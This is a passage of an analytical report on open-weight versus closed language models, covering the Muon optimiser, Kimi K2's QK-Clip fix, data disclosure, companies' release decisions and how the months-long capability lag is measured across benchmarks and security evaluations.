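Their estimate may be too high. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford tuned AdamW and its rivals with equal care and found that optimisers of Muon's kind were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If methods in general improve threefold a year, a twofold saving is worth about seven and a half months of progress, while a 1.1-fold saving is worth about one month. Either way, Muon came from outside the large laboratories, which counts against Aschenbrenner's description of public research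 as "surprisingly irrelevant".

### Kimi K2 and the exploding scores

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train by the 6ND rule, about thirty times as much as Moonlight. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the company ran into problems while scaling up, in a trial model with 53 billion parameters.

The trouble came from the scores that attention computes from queries and keys, the largest of which soon passed 1,000 in the trial. Softmax, which turns the scores into weights, is exponential, so a token whose score is 10 points above another's gets about 22,000 times its weight. Scores in the thousands can make the loss jump or ruin the run. Moonshot had seen such large scores more often with Muon than with AdamW.

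Two known remedies did not suit K2. Capping the scores after the network calculates them does not stop the queries and keys from growing. Rescaling the queries and keys works in many models, but it requires the full keys, and K2 had adopted DeepSeek's compressed attention memory, which never computes them in full when the model is in use.

Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, changes the weights that produce the queries and keys. Attention runs in several parallel copies, called heads, and after each training step QK-Clip checks the largest score, S, in each head. If S is above 100, it multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √(100/S). For a head with a top score of 400, this halves both sets of weights, and since a score is a query times a key, the top score falls to 100. One set of key weights records position and serves all the heads, so QK-Clip leaves it unchanged and multiplies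 the matching query weights by 100/S instead. Only a few heads ever exceeded the limit. In the full run, the largest scores stayed at 100 for roughly the first 30% of training and then fell without further clipping. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with no spikes in the loss.

Moonshot published the fix for this problem with the model. A rival that had read only Jordan's post would have run into it on its own, perhaps in the middle of a training run costing millions of dollars.

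### Borrowing among rivals

K2 itself largely reused a published design. Moonshot kept DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers and eight active experts per token, but expanded the pool of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the attention heads from 128 to 64. To explain these changes, Moonshot reported that the larger pool reached the same loss with about 13% less compute in small experiments, and that keeping 128 heads would have lowered the loss by around 1% at most but increased the compute needed for long texts by 83%.

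DeepSeek then adopted Moonshot's version of Muon, using it to train most of the 1.6 trillion parameters in the model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). According to *MeqMuon* (2026), which proposes a further refinement, the one visible difference in the rescaling rule is that DeepSeek uses a factor of 0.18 instead of Moonshot's 0.2. DeepSeek didn't need QK-Clip, because its new attention design lets it rescale queries and keys directly.

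V4 also uses an idea from ByteDance. In a Transformer, each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers that passes up through the network. ByteDance had proposed carrying several such lists side by side and letting the network learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when many of these layers were stacked. It therefore required the table of mixing weights to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each add up to 1. Mixing can then average the lists but cannot amplify them, however many layers there are. DeepSeek published the problem it had found in ByteDance's idea at scale, as another company had done with Muon.

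Other developers also adopted Muon. PyTorch reports that the Chinese company Zhipu used it for GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter American model that Arcee trained with Muon on 17 trillion tokens. PyTorch now includes the optimiser, with Moonshot's rescaling as an option, so a newcomer can use it with a few lines of code.

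Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, a year after K2. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on the model, claims that changes to the architecture, training and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. This self-reported gain is close to the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the whole field up to 2023. It suggests that a company working largely in public can still improve at roughly that pace.

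### Weights without the data

These reports give plenty of detail about architecture and optimisers but much less about data. The table compares two of them with the account of Olmo 3, Ai2's fully open model. The compute figures are calculated using the 6ND rule.

| | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Described in detail; 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion active | Described in detail; 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active | Described in detail, with the training code; 32 billion parameters, all active |
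| Optimiser | Muon with QK-Clip, with the algorithm | Muon, with the algorithm and its constants | AdamW, with all settings and code |
| Pre-training tokens | 15.5 trillion | 33 trillion | About 6 trillion |
| Pre-training data | Four broad categories and a method for rewording text | Less than a page on how DeepSeek built the collection | The text itself |
| Reinforcement learning | Tool use in real and simulated settings, tasks with checkable answers, and the model's grading of its own work | Separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions | The problems, the answers and the code |
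| Pre-training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Moonshot names K2's four categories of text as web pages, code, mathematics and "knowledge", which is too little detail for a competitor to rebuild the collection. Its method for rewording text is useful, though. To get more out of scarce good text without training on the same words repeatedly, Moonshot had a language model rewrite passages in different styles and checked that the meaning hadn't changed. In a test on short factual questions, a model trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8% correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewordings answered 28.9%. Any developer with a capable model can copy the procedure, which modestly eases the shortage of text that Aschenbrenner expected to stop the followers.

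Zhipu's launch announcement for GLM-5 is similarly detailed. It gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which imply about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Outsiders can therefore calculate the training compute of the main Chinese models, which they cannot do for GPT-5 or Claude.

Moonshot disclosed more of its engineering with K3. The launch post, Kimi (2026), describes a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) lists three pieces of training software that came with the weights. One, AgentENV, runs the isolated virtual computers in which the model practises tasks during reinforcement learning. Software of this sort spares later developers some of the work Meta had to do in 2024, when it built its own tools for keeping thousands of chips running.

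K3's post-training also resembles V4's. *Kimi K3*, a set of independent study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, describes nine expert models that Moonshot trained for different areas and levels of effort and then merged into one. DeepSeek had trained and merged separate experts in the same way. In both cases, the final model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the experts assign to each word. The two reports outline the method clearly, but anyone reproducing it would still have to assemble thousands of practice problems and a way of marking each one.

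Code releases are partial too. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on how much their developers disclose, found that Moonshot had published code for some parts of K2's training, such as the optimiser, but not for the whole process.

Ai2's Olmo 3 release gives researchers material that these releases omit. The training text comes from web pages, scientific PDFs, code and mathematics, and Ai2 published the mixture for each stage of training along with intermediate versions of the model. The post-training data includes answers generated by other developers' open-weight models. Ai2 also supplies a tool that searches the training text for passages matching the model's output.

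Researchers had found that Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics even when they were rewarded at random, which suggested that training was bringing out something the models had already absorbed from their data. Nobody outside Alibaba could check this because the data were private. Ai2 removed the test questions from Olmo 3's training problems, repeated the random-reward experiment on Olmo 3 and saw no such gain. Researchers studying reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 can therefore be more confident that an improvement comes from the method.

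Ai2 estimated the cost of the 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million, based on 1,024 H100 chips running for 56 days at $2 per chip per hour. Few other developers are in Ai2's position. It is a non-profit institute with no product to protect, and in 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million to build open models.

In August 2026, Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI and found that none supplied the required information about training data. The definition requires developers to describe all their training data, including data they cannot share, to explain how they obtained, selected and filtered it, and to list the parts that others can download or buy. Mozilla's count covers prominent models, and fuller releases exist. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that published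 its model's weights, data and training code.

Even companies willing to share their methods have reasons to keep their data private. One is competition, since a good collection is expensive to build and rivals cannot work it out from the weights. Another is legal risk, because a developer that lists its sources makes it easier for copyright holders to sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

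### Companies that changed course

Meta changed course the most sharply. In an open letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost it little. He also wanted Meta never again to depend on a rival's closed platform, as it had on Apple's. A year later he wrote that more capable systems would bring new safety risks, so Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta released Muse Spark, its next flagship after Llama 4, as a closed model in April 2026.

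Bloomberg had offered a commercial explanation in December 2025, when it reported that Meta was turning from open models towards one it could sell. Rivals had also benefited from Meta's openness. DeepSeek, for instance, used Llama models as the base for two of the small reasoning models it released with R1.

In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, and the Hindustan Times reported that Zuckerberg had urged the United States to lower its barriers to open models. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and is meant to run on a user's own device, so it hardly competes with Meta's closed model, Spark. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta used Spark to train Glimmer. For each token, Meta recorded Spark's 256 highest scores for what should come next, out of a vocabulary of about 202,000, and trained Glimmer on those scores as well as on the text. The published method is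 of limited use to other developers because only Meta has Spark's scores.

OpenAI, by contrast, became somewhat more open. In August 2025 it released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman had said in January that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on openness, and at the launch he said he wanted the world to build on American models that reflect democratic values. The release also made business sense, because some customers will not send their data to an outside company and were otherwise choosing Chinese models. OpenAI published the architecture and the computing time used to train the larger model, 2.1 million H100-hours. It described the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge.

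Alibaba did more than almost any other company to supply open models, but it offers Qwen 4 only through an interface and had already kept Qwen3-Max closed. The likely reason is money. Customers will pay most to use the strongest model, and although a free model can bring them to Alibaba's cloud business, they can just as easily run it on someone else's machines.

Amazon, which faces the same choice, kept its earlier Nova models closed but released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Amazon earns money whenever someone rents its computers, whoever built the model. In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu thanks Amazon's and Google's cloud services among the companies that offered its model to customers. A strong free model of its own lets Amazon host one without paying a supplier, and takes business from laboratories that depend on selling access.

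Google DeepMind has changed how it publishes papers more than how it releases models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made researchers' papers harder to approve and was holding back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. A researcher there told the newspaper that he could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was changing its policies to preserve its teams' ability to do so. The commercial motive is fairly clear, since OpenAI built ChatGPT on the Transformer design that Google had published. But a six-month delay slows followers much less than permanent secrecy would, and it doesn't slow them at all if someone else finds the idea in the meantime.

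### If the Chinese companies stopped

The supply of strong open models depends on the decisions of a few companies. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu kept their next models closed, people could keep using K3 and V4, because the developers can't recall weights that others have downloaded. But the best new open models would then come from companies like Amazon, and Raschka puts Ergo about three months behind the strongest Chinese open model.

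In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla recorded as the first list-price increase for an open model. Diogenes / Oratis describe the licence on K3's weights as more restrictive than the one on its accompanying software, although Lv calls it a modified form of the permissive MIT licence. Mozilla also reports that the US government debated banning open models and decided against it. Such a ban could cut off American customers even if Chinese companies kept releasing weights.

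Developers also have reasons to stay open. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a closed model gives only a short-lived advantage and that publishing helps to attract talented people. Open weights let foreign customers use a Chinese model without sending their data to its developer, and they let a company short of chips leave some of the computing to others. A company can also release a very large model and keep many of its customers, because the model is hard to run. K3's parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, and Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked chips, so most users will pay someone, often Moonshot, to run it for them. If one of the three companies closed its models, the others would gain the outside developers who had relied on them.

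Laboratories that train their own models need their rivals' technical reports more than their weights, because the reports explain the methods. Moonshot started from DeepSeek's architecture, and DeepSeek adopted Moonshot's version of the Muon optimizer. If each kept its next improvement secret, each would have to repeat more of the other's work, with fewer chips than the American companies they are trying to catch. Each would still have a reason to stop publishing first, since it could keep reading what the others publish.

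## 2024–2026: how far open models lag, and how the lag is measured

Llama 3.1 405B took 16 months to match GPT-4, according to a 2024 report by Epoch AI. In an analysis published in December 2026, Raschka found that it was 71 days behind the first closed model with the same score. Both figures are correct, but they measure the lag from different closed models.

Epoch AI counted forward from a closed model to the open-weight model that matched it, while Raschka counted back from an open-weight model to the first closed model that scored as well. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B 71 days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Llama surpassed GPT-4 and matched its successor, GPT-4o, so its release closed a 16-month gap with GPT-4 and a ten-week gap with GPT-4o.

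Most people want to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long it will take for an open-weight model to match today's best model. Nobody can measure this lag until the match happens. On 3 December 2026, for example, no open-weight model had matched the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. An average of completed cases leaves out unmatched models like this one, so it makes recent lags look too short. The backward-looking lag avoids this problem because it compares two models that already exist. It measures how out of date the best open-weight model is, but it does not predict how long the next catch-up will take.

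### From a year to four months

Ben Cottier, who led the 2024 report, told TIME that the best open model was about a year behind closed ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML.

The capability gap was also large at the end of 2024. Epoch AI found that o1 scored 20 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond than the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, and 29 points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. A few weeks later DeepSeek released R1, which came within about four points of o1 on GPQA Diamond by the developers' own figures. Because one release can nearly close a gap in scores, a gap measured on a single day is weak evidence of the trend.

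To compare models across several years, Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. No single benchmark could cover the whole period, because the models of 2023 would all score nearly the same on a test hard enough for those of 2026.

In October 2025 Epoch AI plotted the best ECI score at each date alongside the best open-weight score, then measured how much later open-weight models reached the same scores. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3, although its headline gave the lag as three months. The average difference in score was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The gap had varied a lot. On this measure it closed completely in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 128, which Epoch AI treated as level with the 130 scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then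 the best closed model. OpenAI reopened the gap in September with its o1 models.

In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the study with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which no model of any kind was clearly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. This is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind, because four months lies well inside the October interval and the October study averaged over scores rather than days.

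The four months and the 8 points also seem inconsistent. On Epoch AI's scale, the leading closed models rose from 127 points in March 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) to 159 in April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro), or about 15 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes a little over six months.

The difference comes from the rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if its main score is lower. When Epoch AI required the main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months, which matches the arithmetic.

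Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how much the rule can matter. It scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so K2.6 was five months behind under the strict rule. If differences of up to three points could be noise, K2.6 would count as level with every closed model until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3, on 5 February 2026, and its lag would be two and a half months.

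A model with few test results has a less certain score, so the lenient rule more easily counts it as level with a better model. Open-weight models with few published results can therefore look closer to the frontier than they are. Closed models had been ahead for six months on the best estimate, and for four months beyond reasonable doubt.

### Public and private tests

Developers can easily train towards a public benchmark. They may do it by accident, because copies of the questions end up in web text, or on purpose, by writing practice tasks that resemble the questions. A private benchmark makes both harder because its questions are unpublished.

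A 2026 analysis measured the lag on nine public and eight private benchmarks. The analysts set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open-weight model did. This gave about 110 measurements. Open-weight models were 4–6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the private ones. On both types of benchmark, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

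These lags are longer than Raschka's partly because the analysts counted differently. Raschka considers only the newest closed score that an open-weight model has reached. The analysts counted every threshold the first time an open-weight model crossed it, so a single model like Llama 3.1 405B could add both a 16-month gap and a 71-day gap to the average. This method lengthens the lag on both kinds of test, so it does not explain why the lag is nearly twice as long on the private ones. Subject matter might explain some of the difference, because the lag was longest on reasoning tests, and all three of those were private.

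The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in five subjects and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had placed V4 Pro level with closed models about two months old. The table shows some of the scores.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
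| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Shown to few outsiders | 46% | 63% | 79% |

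V4 Pro was within a point of Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and ahead of it in mathematics, but 16 or 17 points behind on the two tests with unpublished questions. We would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained towards public tests, but V4 Pro was also 14 points behind on the security test, which is public. Science questions and school mathematics have become too easy to separate models that all score about 90% or more, so part of the pattern comes from how hard the tests are rather than whether their questions are public.

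To combine the results, CAISI used a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI reports a model's ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

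CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a rival, but it chose its set of tests before it saw the results. It also rated Zhipu's next model more favorably. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Zhipu had described the model's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight coding model at the time, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8.

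### Long tasks and computer security

Most of these benchmarks consist of fairly short problems. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. The horizon of closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag makes their horizon 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as that of open-weight models. If the best closed model has a horizon of 12 hours, about that of Claude Opus 4.6, the best open-weight model has one of about seven hours.

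Mozilla also found that the horizon of open-weight models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. But Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and it isn't reliable enough to support such a forecast.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag in computer security because the lag is all the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of 4–7 months. The institute had measured a lag of 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

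AISI got the lower end of the range from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The upper end comes from simulated company networks that a model has to break into without help. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then got stuck, and on average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI gives the network results less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few networks.

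Other security tests give similar results. Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes a separate ECI for computer security. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 reached the level on that index that the best closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier. The same list puts open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs of half-built IKEA pieces. Few developers have probably trained for that task, so the result fits the pattern of longer lags on unfamiliar tests.

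### Several lags for one model

A model's measured lag can depend more on the test than on the model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates backward-looking lags from version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The table shows these lags alongside the government institutes' results for the same models.

| Open-weight model | Measure | Closed model it matched | Lag |
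|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, security | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
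| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

V4 Pro lagged the frontier by less than GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, but by more on the institutes' tests.

Scoring old models on new tests can also distort the measured lag. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found the widest lag on record for DeepSeek-V3, which was 9.8 months behind in December 2024. On the scores in Epoch AI's October 2025 study, the first closed models better than V3 were OpenAI's o1 models, released only three and a half months before it. The Artificial Analysis index applies the hard tests of 2026 to every model. Models from 2023 and 2024 fail most of them, so their ranking depends on small differences in a few correct answers. A drop in the lag from ten months to three on such an index may therefore reflect a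 change in how well the tests suit the models.

### The position in December 2026

Raschka avoided some of this trouble by using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different periods on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 93 days behind. It scored 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, matching Claude Fable 5, and was 177 days behind.

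Moonshot had released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, when the lag was only 64 days. The other 29 days are the time since then, because a model's backward-looking lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model replaces it. Release-day figures therefore measure each model's lag at its lowest. Moonshot's previous model, K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, and K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later. Between those releases, a customer using Moonshot's latest open weights would have been about 145 days behind on average. This is one reason Raschka's figures for individual releases show a shorter lag than Epoch AI's averages over all days.

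On 3 December, the capability gap was larger than the open-weight models' 93-day lag would suggest. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368, which was 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. That lead was more than twice K3.1 Pro's 14-point lead over Ergo.

The gap had looked small on 1 September, when Mozilla recorded a difference of three points between the best closed and open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then at version 4.1.1, and five points on the ECI. Points on one index can't be compared with points on another. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in its index from version to version, so the measured gap can change even if the models don't.

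Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. When Moonshot announced K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building websites, in a ranking based on blind votes by developers. On professional office work, Mozilla found that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points. Under the usual Elo formula, that means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The gap was wider still at finding several facts scattered through a very long text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

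Moonshot's K3 did worse in computer security, where the British and American institutes' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder judged this consistent with the 4–7 month lag that AISI had already reported. America's lead had disappeared in one popular kind of programming but was still substantial elsewhere.

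All these figures describe the best open-weight model, which few people can run themselves. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best model for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less.

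### Which way the errors push

If open developers train towards public tests more than closed developers do, the lag looks shorter than it is. Epoch AI thinks they do and warns that its four-month estimate may be too low for this reason. The lag in everyday work may be longer even than the lag on private tests. Large closed laboratories have more paying business customers, whose use of a model shows where it fails, and a developer can also train for the general kinds of task that private tests contain. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has measured it.

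Faulty hosting makes the lag look longer than it is. People who run private tests do not want to send their questions to a Chinese developer, so they often use an open-weight model hosted by another company that promises not to keep the data. Some of these companies have software bugs that make the models perform worse, and the errors can be hard to notice. CAISI avoided the problem by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and checked its set-up by first reproducing the developers' published scores on tests such as GPQA Diamond. It still found lags of eight and six months, so bad hosting cannot be the main reason for long lags on private tests.

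Smaller testing choices also affect the measured gap. CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu recommended when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and scores fell by 5–10% without that prompt. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

Private tests can also favour closed models. Evaluators have to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model, and OpenAI had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, a private set of very hard mathematics problems. If such access raised closed models' scores, they reached each threshold earlier than they should have, and the measured lag is too long.

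Untested models can make the measured lag too long or too short. The lag looks too long if nobody has tested the first open-weight model to reach a given score, because it is then measured to a later model that reached the same score. Epoch AI suspected this in October 2025, when it had too few results to score OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and another recent open-weight model. If the untested model is instead the first closed one to reach the score, the lag looks too short. Evaluators also usually test more closed models than open ones, which makes the lag look longer by giving closed models more chances of a lucky high score.

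Release dates understate the lag between laboratories when closed laboratories hold finished models longer than open ones do. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. The article assumes that Anthropic's Mythos reached the same stage in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company released Fable 5. Open developers also need time between training and release, so only the extra delay at closed laboratories adds to the lag. If a closed laboratory waits two months longer than an open one, a public lag of four months means a lag of six months between the laboratories.

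These errors do not simply cancel out. The strict version of Epoch AI's study, CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 and the security tests all suggest that the best open-weight models of 2026 lag by about six months. Estimates of three months or less come mostly from release-day comparisons on public tests, and estimates of eight months or more mostly from private tests.

### A steady lag or a cycle

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles, rather than staying fairly steady around the average of three or four months. In their view, a closed laboratory starts each cycle by jumping ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out what it did and close the gap. They identify three eras so far: larger and larger models, then models that reason before they answer, then agents that work on long tasks with tools. They compare models in each era using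 benchmarks from that period, because people stop caring about a benchmark once most models do well on it.

Their main claim is that open-weight models take about half as long to catch up in each new era. At the start of the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 on their combined scale, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the start of the second, R1 was only 12.1 points behind. The table lists their cases and adds a comparison with how often the leading closed laboratories released a model. They do not state the first catch-up time, so this report counts it from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

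| Closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time to catch up | Average time between closed releases | Closed releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days | 3.6 |

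Open developers now catch up in much less time, but the time between closed releases has also fallen sharply. Measured in closed releases rather than months, open developers have not become faster and may have become slightly slower. Closed laboratories now release smaller improvements more often, so the first model of an era may be easier to match. The halving also rests on three eras, and the authors chose each era's starting point, models and tests. If the third era started with GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, which it outscored on the authors' own tests, the time to catch up fell from 8.5 months to six, well short of a halving.

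An open model that matches the first model of an era can still trail the frontier. When DeepSeek caught up with o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI had been selling o3 for a month. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on 20 April 2026, but three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored nearly seven ECI points higher than K2.6. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge limits to their scores. K3 beat Fable 5 on their scale, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

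The cyclical view still explains why the lag has not been constant. On the ECI, the gap closed in mid-2024, when closed developers were mostly making GPT-4-class models cheaper and faster, and opened again as soon as OpenAI released a new kind of model. The average lag of three or four months is accurate, but it combines periods when open-weight models were level with closed ones and periods when they were far behind.

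The longer-run trend is less clear. The lag has grown since R1 in the comparison of 17 benchmarks but shrunk since 2025 in AISI's security tests. Part of the disagreement may come from the starting point. January 2025 was an unusually good month for open models, so a trend measured from then is likely to show the lag growing.

In April 2026 AISI measured some of its largest jumps ever in computer security capability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in June were older than both, and AISI cautions that its figure of 4–7 months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

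## 2026: compute or know-how as the source of the lead

By the best estimates for 2026, the strongest open-weight models were about six months behind the best closed ones. The leading companies had more chips and kept some of their methods secret, and the lag does not show how much each contributed. A developer that is behind can learn missing methods from published recipes or rediscover them, but it still has to pay for the chips.

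In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used test scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of the difference in scores came from compute and how much from better methods.

### A regression on 809 models

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, adjusted so that guessing earns nothing. Percentages are awkward to compare because a model that already scores 95% has little room to rise. Mertens and colleagues therefore converted each score y into log-odds, the natural logarithm of y/(1 − y). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a given step in log-odds moves the score less and less as it nears 0% or 100%. They fitted this equation:

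ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

Here β₀ is a constant, cᵢ is the training compute of model i, calculated with the 6ND rule, and β is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. δₜ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures progress that every developer shared. νⱼ is the same for all models from one developer, and is the "secret sauce" of the title. The residual εᵢ is how much better or worse a model did than its compute, release date and developer would predict.

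The estimate of β is 0.79. Any other term can be converted to a multiple of compute by dividing it by β and raising 10 to the result. Models from the last of the three periods scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than comparable models from the first, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. Meanwhile, the compute of the top-scoring model grew roughly 5,000-fold. The table shows what these changes would do to a model that starts at 50%.

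| Change | Added log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 0.79 | 69% |
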